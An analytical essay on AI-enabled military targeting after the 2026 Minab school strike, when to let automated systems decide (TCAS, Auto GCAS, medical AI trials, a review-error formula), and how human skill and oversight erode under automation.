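Target counts for the following days are inconsistent. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) gives nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives about 5,000 in 96 hours and reports that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of them. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

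One person reviewing targets without a break for the first 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. The military had many more people than that, but it hasn't published how many reviewed targets. If a proper check takes an hour, including comparing old and new satellite images and searching for the site online, checking 1,000 targets would have required 100 people working ten hours each.

The reviews didn't all have to happen on the day of the strikes. Many targets came from lists that analysts had prepared long before, and Albergotti reports that reviewers normally check such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Over two days, 50 people would be enough. The calculation shows that careful review would have required a large staff working on little else, not that it was impossible.

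US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline goes further than the findings it reports. If the one remaining person had spent two ten-hour days reviewing all 1,000 targets, they would have had 72 seconds for each. The original team of ten could have spent 12 minutes on each.

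Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If each target took an hour to check, 1,000 people would have to be checking targets at all times. Generating targets faster saves time overall only if the military checks them less thoroughly, automates the checks, or leaves most of the targets unused.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

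The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the two, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the US military, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used this label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

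In March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, the military opened a formal investigation in which investigators would interview everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026).

There should have been several chances to catch the error. US doctrine requires targeting officers to confirm a target's current status rather than rely on an old database label. Military lawyers also review targets. Albergotti's sources say that if reviewers notice anything odd in the final days, they normally request a computer-vision comparison of satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

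These checks were less independent than they looked. If three reviewers each independently catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past them. But if all three rely on the same wrong database entry, they will probably all miss it. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers, whose review couldn't have exposed the mistake if it started from the DIA's label.

According to Bloomberg, one analyst noticed the school in 2019 but recorded the changes in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst who says staff repeatedly warned their superiors about outdated records. The agency's rules required a new review of each developed target every three to five years, but many facilities went far longer without one.

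### How much the software contributed

Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades.

Klare also reports the officials' view, but says elsewhere in the article that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's version seems more likely for a fixed site that the military had known about for years. But some of it describes how targeting usually works rather than what the records for Minab show.

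Bloomberg's findings in September gave AI a larger role, but as one of several causes. Investigators blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also lists excessive trust in AI. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged none for Minab.

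If that account is right, part of the failure was an error of omission. Staff could have made this error by assuming that Maven would alert them to any problem, even without relying on a false output that identified the school as a base.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed. Adding the feature doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because a product can work as designed and still lack a check its users assume it has.

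Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI mistook a school for a base. In their view, the software could make the error more dangerous without creating it, because fast processing turned old records into strikes and gave people fewer chances to check them. They argue that the friction these systems remove gives people room to doubt and verify. Völkerrechtsblog raises the same concern and argues that commanders' legal duty to verify a target extends to the reliability of any AI system involved in choosing it.

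Outdated information can also lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an old map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two US strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These cases show that such disasters can happen without Maven, but they don't refute the argument about speed, which concerns how many errors get through when the military strikes hundreds of targets a day.

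Some evidence suggests that speed contributed to the error. When the DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to consult recent satellite images from another agency, and Völkerrechtsblog says reports attributed the lack of proper checks to the fast-moving start of the campaign. But people who looked outside the database found the school quickly. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A few extra minutes could have been enough for someone to find it online, though even an extra hour might not have helped if it was spent on the same records.

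Maven was only one reason for the pace. Commanders also had orders for an extensive assault. Cuts to civilian-harm staff had removed people whose job was to look for schools, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

The final report could settle some of these questions. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. Yet leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence for months, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told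 staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

### Oversight in the United States and Britain

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern, because the people who approved the target didn't know it was a school. It also suggests that slowing the software down wouldn't be enough, because the reviewers needed better information as well as more time.

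The Pentagon has its own guidelines for responsible AI, but few people to apply them. The office that has overseen this work since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor (described in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also said that AI projects didn't always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the auditors surveyed included weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage.

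Britain is building a similar network. In May 2025 its Ministry of Defence announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, that would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces to find and strike targets faster. The ministry's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase does not specify how much time a person should get to review a target or what information they should see.

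In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British plans over human control and the risk to civilians, and faults the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure also weakens oversight, because the ministry can't work out how many errors its reviewers miss without knowing which strikes hit the wrong people.

### The military case for AI targeting

Commanders value these tools mainly for their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said they sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". Speed is especially useful against moving targets such as mobile missile launchers, which may stay in one place for only a few minutes and might fire and escape during a slow review. Klare says US officials also valued being able to strike Iran again before its forces could rebuild what they had lost.

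The argument for speed is much weaker for buildings. The school in Minab had stood for years, so another day's delay would have done the military little harm unless it had to hit the neighbouring base on the first morning to achieve surprise. Even then, reviewers could have checked the site earlier. The ICRC notes that slowing down, which the US Army calls "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

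Supporters also argue that AI can protect civilians. The laws of war require commanders to take all feasible precautions and to assess the information available to them, and software can search far more of that information than people can. Albergotti thinks an AI system probably would not have made the mistake in Minab, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps will catch similar errors, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

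More accurate targeting would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose AI cuts the share of wrongly chosen targets from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, but also lets the military strike 3,000 targets instead of 1,000. Mistaken strikes then rise from two to three. Faster strikes might also save lives by shortening a war, so accuracy alone isn't enough to infer the total effect on civilians.

The case that AI protects civilians is stronger for software that looks for reasons not to strike. Suppose one target in a list of 1,000 is really a school, and a checking program flags 90% of such errors along with 5% of legitimate targets. It would flag about 51 targets, nearly all of them legitimate. That many false alarms would be a nuisance in a fire-camera control room, but here the flags would be useful because reviewers could spend almost 20 times as long on each of the 51 as they could when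 dividing their time among all 1,000.

The program would still miss one wrong target in ten, and reviewers might stop examining targets it hadn't flagged, much as some staff reportedly relied on Maven to warn them about Minab. Reviewers would therefore need to keep checking a sample of the other 949 targets. The program would also have to use sources beyond the military's own database, since checking the target against the DIA's label would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a base.

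## When it is better to let the machine decide

Reviewers with more time and better records might have spotted the school in Minab. But a human check can cause more harm than it prevents when a decision leaves no time for review, or when the reviewers would make more mistakes than the machine.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which shows pilots nearby traffic and gives instructions for avoiding a collision when one becomes likely. It exchanges signals with other aircraft's transponders and calculates how soon each aircraft will be closest. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes what happens above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" and highlights the other aircraft. The pilots should look for it but not manoeuvre, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. With 35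 seconds left, TCAS commands a climb or descent, which the pilots should establish within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate the commands so that the aircraft move apart.

TCAS is formally at level 4 on the ten-level scale, because it only suggests an action and the pilots still fly the manoeuvre. But if pilots have to obey it, TCAS determines the action and is therefore the decision-maker. In 2002, not all airlines followed the rule that pilots must obey TCAS.

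On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

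| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
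| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew had followed its own procedures. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing operator's manual gave it to TCAS. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

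The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would probably have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other did not, so all crews needed the same rule.

There were good reasons to give TCAS priority. It issues a command only when other safeguards, including the controller's, have failed or are not working well enough. The UN aviation agency ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) adds that the controller may not know about the command and that the two aircraft's commands complement each other. A crew that ignores its command also endangers the other aircraft, because doing so limits the manoeuvres the other aircraft's TCAS can choose. According to ICAO's training material, the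 other system then works less well than if the first aircraft had no TCAS.

That material had told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller since 1997. In January 2001, a similar conflict between commands led to a near miss between two airliners over Japan, in which people were injured. In August 2002, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked states to ensure that their aviation rules and airlines' manuals stressed the importance of obeying TCAS. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004), ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003 to require crews to obey a TCAS command immediately, even if a controller contradicts it. Controllers must also stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports following a TCAS command.

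TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary commands. Olszta and Olson report in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that some aviation organisations want fewer of them, especially when aircraft are already safely separated by 500 or 1,000 feet. But obeying an unnecessary command usually means only a short climb or descent, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on both aircraft. The crew also has no time to work out whether a command is necessary.

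TCAS has limited authority. It gives no commands below about 1,000 feet, and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over it. It also can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Pilots therefore still have to look out for other aircraft.

### Taking control at the last moment

A pilot must be conscious to obey TCAS, and high-speed turns can make fighter pilots pass out. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can therefore fly the aircraft itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and warns the pilot if a crash is likely. If the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a steep climb and then returns control, according to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*.

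Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. If the system had needed the pilot's approval, the student would have died.

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose. If the system took control ten seconds before a possible impact, it would often interrupt pilots who were about to pull up. Waiting until the last moment avoids most of these interruptions. It also gives the system better evidence that the pilot needs help, since an alert pilot would normally have acted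 by then. A pilot who disagrees can override the system.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated and come from organisations that helped develop the system. Either count exceeds the ten pilots the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's entire remaining service life.

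*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these crashes. In tests, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If real emergencies resembled the tests, the true failure rate would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

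Delaying Auto GCAS also did harm. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of crash data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without relating them to hours flown. In his own analysis, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. More air forces now want this protection. In December 2026, Israel's defence ministry signed a contract to fit such a system to its F-16s, according to the newspaper Maariv (2026).

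### When human review adds errors

Most automated decisions leave more time for a person to check them, but checking still helps only if the benefit exceeds the cost. As in the formula for override rates, *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *r* the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden. Let *M* be the harm from a machine error, *O* the harm from a wrong override, and *D* the cost of delay and staff time per case. Review does more good than harm on average if:

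*ecM* > (1 − *e*)*rO* + *D*

Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and reviewers catch half of its errors but also override 3% of its correct outputs. For every 100 cases, the reviewers prevent one error and add about three.

The table shows the results for 10,000 cases. In the last column, reviewers see only the machine's 1,000 lowest-confidence cases, which are assumed to contain 80% of its errors.

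| | No review | Review everything | Review the 1,000 least certain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| Errors added by reviewers | 0 | 294 | 25 |
| Wrong final decisions | 200 | 394 | 145 |

Reviewing everything nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, even though these reviewers are fairly good. The machine is right 49 times as often as it is wrong, so the reviewers have far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. If they still caught half of the errors, they could wrongly override only about 1% of correct outputs before they increased the number of wrong decisions.

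If both kinds of error are equally harmful and delay does no harm, review helps only when *e* > *r* / (*c* + *r*). For these reviewers, the machine would have to be wrong in more than 5.7% of cases for review to help.

Real reviewers can be much worse. The results for the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment correspond to *c* = 45.5% and *r* = 17.7%, so these radiologists would improve on the suggestions only if more than 28% of the suggestions were wrong. This is a rough estimate from an artificial test, and not every wrong rating harms a patient. But it shows that specialists would have to be very accurate to improve on a good machine.

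Unequal harms can reverse the result. In the 2% example, ignoring delay, review is worthwhile if a machine error does more than about three times the harm of a wrong override. Wrongly bombing a school is far worse than wrongly cancelling most strikes, so even reviewers who often reject valid targets could be worth having.

Selective review does best in the table, but it depends on the machine correctly identifying doubtful cases. A machine that rates its worst mistakes as high-confidence would send reviewers the wrong cases. None of these figures includes deskilling, the loss of human skill from handing over decisions, which may become apparent only years later.

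### Do people and AI do better together?

AI usually helps people do better than they would alone, but people and AI together rarely do better than whichever is better alone. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for these findings, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments that combined people with AI.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 85%. Together they are 15 percentage points more accurate than the person alone, but 5 points less accurate than the AI alone. An experiment that compares only people with and without AI would show an improvement, but not that the AI should have decided alone.

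Turchi and colleagues blame the rarity of successful human-AI combinations partly on designs that pay too little attention to who is deciding, what they know and how they work with the AI. They don't conclude that people should step aside, and they suggest that a slightly less accurate AI could lead to better decisions if people understood it better. That is plausible, but an organisation should compare this arrangement with the AI working alone before relying on it.

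The 2024 meta-analysis is also dated, because it covers experiments with older AI systems. As AI improves, a human reviewer whose ability stays the same has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they might wrongly change. Newer tests suggest that AI already does much better than generalist doctors on some diagnostic tasks.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors. They ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses before agreeing on one. Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors managed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and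 the doctors 47%.

To improve on a system that is right 83% of the time, reviewers would have to reject its wrong diagnoses at nearly five times the rate at which they reject its correct ones. Generalists who can diagnose only about a third of the cases themselves would probably struggle to do that, though specialists might do better. Syzov (2026), writing in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, notes that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, and that the study compared the AI with neither. Syzov also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, so newer ones may raise the score further.

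The cases were simulations, and the study "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). A correct diagnosis also doesn't determine which treatment the patient would choose. The results are strong evidence for letting the AI lead on diagnosis in cases like these, but they don't show how it would perform on a busy ward. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

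### AI that decides how many doctors look

A breast-screening trial in Sweden, MASAI, gave AI a smaller decision to make. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard arrangement or to one in which AI decided whether one radiologist or two would read each scan. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to one radiologist instead of two. That works out to 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the measured 44% reduction in reading workload.

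The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
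| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The researchers chose this outcome because a missed cancer matters more than the number of readings saved. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .41), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

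The trial shows that most scans don't need a second radiologist when AI chooses which ones need closer attention. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI can replace radiologists. The AI also helped with detection, which may explain some of the extra cancers found, so the benefit can't all be credited to its choice of how many radiologists should read each scan.

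ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, provides evidence for handing more of the decision to AI. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%), which was enough to count as no worse at finding cancer. A screening programme would also need to know how many healthy women the AI would call back for further tests.

### Four conditions that favour handover

These examples and the review formula suggest four conditions that make handing a decision to a machine more attractive: a clear goal, measured reliability, too little time for a person to decide, and no contested value judgement. They don't all have to hold. The Swedish radiologists weren't short of time, for example, but letting AI allocate their work still had clear benefits.

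An error cannot be defined without a clear goal. TCAS has one, since nobody wants two aircraft to collide. The goal of breast screening is harder to define, because some cancers would never have harmed the patient, but treating them does. A hospital that told an AI simply to find as many cancers as possible could therefore harm patients. The hospital would have to decide how to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary treatment before it could judge whether the AI was making good decisions.

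A machine's reliability has to be measured in conditions like those it will work in. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on breast imaging, describes an AI that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists on scans from earlier experiments. Across a wider set of studies, AI also beat radiologists in such tests, but when researchers used scans from ordinary screening, it did about as well as the radiologists had. The experimental results could persuade a hospital to remove its radiologists, but the results from ordinary screening would justify much less. A good average can also hide poor results for an unusual group of patients, so hospitals would need to check such groups separately.

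Lack of time makes human review less useful, but it doesn't make the machine more accurate. Removing the crews from the Patriot missile system, for example, would not have stopped it from misidentifying friendly aircraft as missiles. A pilot can level off after an unnecessary TCAS command, but an unnecessary missile launch can't be undone. When neither the machine nor the person can decide reliably in time, it may be better to restrict where the machine can act. An army could limit automatic firing to areas that friendly aircraft avoid, much as TCAS gives no commands close to the ground.

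The condition about value judgements is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Software might predict each patient's chance of survival accurately and immediately, but that wouldn't settle who should get the bed. One doctor might favour the patient more likely to survive, another the younger patient, and a third whoever arrived first. Turchi and colleagues similarly distinguish well-defined problems such as weather forecasting from the allocation of healthcare resources, where people disagree about what the problem is.

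There is still a good argument for using the software, because whoever is on duty would also have to make a contested judgement, probably while tired, and patients might get different answers on different nights. A hospital could instead debate the rule in advance, publish it and have the software apply it consistently. People would then have made the value judgement, although some would still object morally to delegating the final choice. Doctors would need the power to depart from the rule for patients its writers hadn't anticipated, and the hospital would have to check whether those exceptions helped more patients than they harmed.

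## How skill and control are lost over time

Doctors can overrule the software that allocates the last intensive-care bed only if they still know how to allocate beds themselves. They learn this mostly by doing it, so handing the decision to software takes away the practice they need to overrule it. Because the loss is gradual, a handover that works well in its first year can leave a hospital unable to take the decision back ten years later.

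### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the loss of skill and control in industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers may automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which in these plants included handling emergencies.

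Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and leave it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

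Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

The skill needed to review an AI system's decisions could be lost over time. The system's first reviewers learned to make those decisions themselves before it was introduced. A test of human oversight in the system's first year therefore measures skills that their successors may never acquire.

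Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms practise every day as part of their normal work, but they get no practice when the automation almost never needs their help. Managers will also find training hardest to justify for these systems.

### A handover that nobody chooses

Skill loss is part of a feedback loop. People come to trust a reliable tool and check it less. The time they save lets the organisation handle more cases or employ fewer people. The remaining staff get less practice, so they depend on the tool more and stopping its use becomes expensive.

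Experiments support the first steps. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied people supervising a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They expected each person's experience of the aid to change their trust and checking in a feedback loop. Failures had stronger effects than a run of correct diagnoses. In earlier studies of a similar task, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without a full check. A failure can therefore slow the loop down only if someone notices it.

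The later steps happen in organisations over years, so laboratory experiments can't show them. A made-up benefits office illustrates how they might follow. Each official has 300 minutes a day for claims and needs 15 minutes to decide one without software.

| | Claims a day | Officials | Minutes per claim | Claims they could decide unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 800 | 40 | 15 | 800 (100%) |
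| Year 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 400 (40%) |
| Year 5 | 1,200 | 6 | 1.5 | 120 (10%) |

At first the officials check every output fully. They find few errors, so they check faster. The backlog clears, and the ministry sends the office more claims. When officials leave, the manager doesn't replace them, because the others seem to be coping. By year 5, some of the six have never decided a claim from scratch.

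Suppose the office then discovers a serious fault in the software. Deciding 1,200 claims a day by hand would take 60 officials, so the office would need 54 more. If recruiting and training each one costs €20,000, returning to manual decisions would cost about €1.1 million, excluding salaries, compared with €600,000 in year 2. A fault that would have led the office to abandon the software in year 2 might not lead it to do so in year 5, even though the fault does the same harm to each family.

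The officials in this office decided how long to spend on a check, the manager decided whether to fill a vacancy, and the ministry decided where to send claims. Each choice was reasonable given the ones before it. Together they led to software determining who gets benefits, although nobody had decided that it should. The written procedure may still require an official to decide every claim.

### What sixteen airline pilots could still do

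Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. With both off during the arrival, the pilots left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They had more trouble controlling speed. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments while breaking off a landing and climbing away.

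The pilots had more trouble without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each new leg of the route. All but one could still tune the older radio beacons. But four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers counted. The pilots mostly remembered how to work the equipment but failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

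The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until a stall warning went off. Half of the 16 set off the warning at least four times.

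Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no earlier results and no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon. In an older experiment that inspired this one, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured the change by training pilots to proficiency, stopping their flying for four months and testing them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

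This pattern is a problem for human review of AI recommendations. Reviewers hardly use hand-eye skills. They have to keep track of a case, notice when something doesn't fit and find out why, and these skills seem to fade first.

Watching the automation closely might help pilots preserve their skills. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors (r = .56), perhaps because they had stopped following the computer's work on ordinary flights. But distraction during the simulation may itself have caused the errors, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

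### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Better-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the video as the doctor works. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

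Four Polish centres began using an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared roughly three months before its introduction with three months after.

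| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

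The centres were taking part in a trial that randomised which patients the doctors examined with AI, not which doctors became used to AI. The before-and-after comparison is therefore observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

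The last row of the table shows that, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less attentive in all their examinations, with the AI only partly making up for it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

If the first explanation is right and using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trials that compare assisted and unassisted examinations by the same doctors will exaggerate AI's benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. In their data, AI appears to raise detection by about 3 percentage points compared with unassisted examinations in the same months, but to lower it by about 3 points compared with the period before AI was introduced.

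Much of the drop came from a few people. Among the five women, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The rate also fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, as we would expect if those centres had had an unusually good autumn. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

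Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are also unlikely to lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues make the same argument themselves to rule out other time effects. Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation than lost ability. Doctors used to waiting for the software's marks may search less carefully on days without them. The harm to patients would be the same, but attention might recover much faster than a lost skill.

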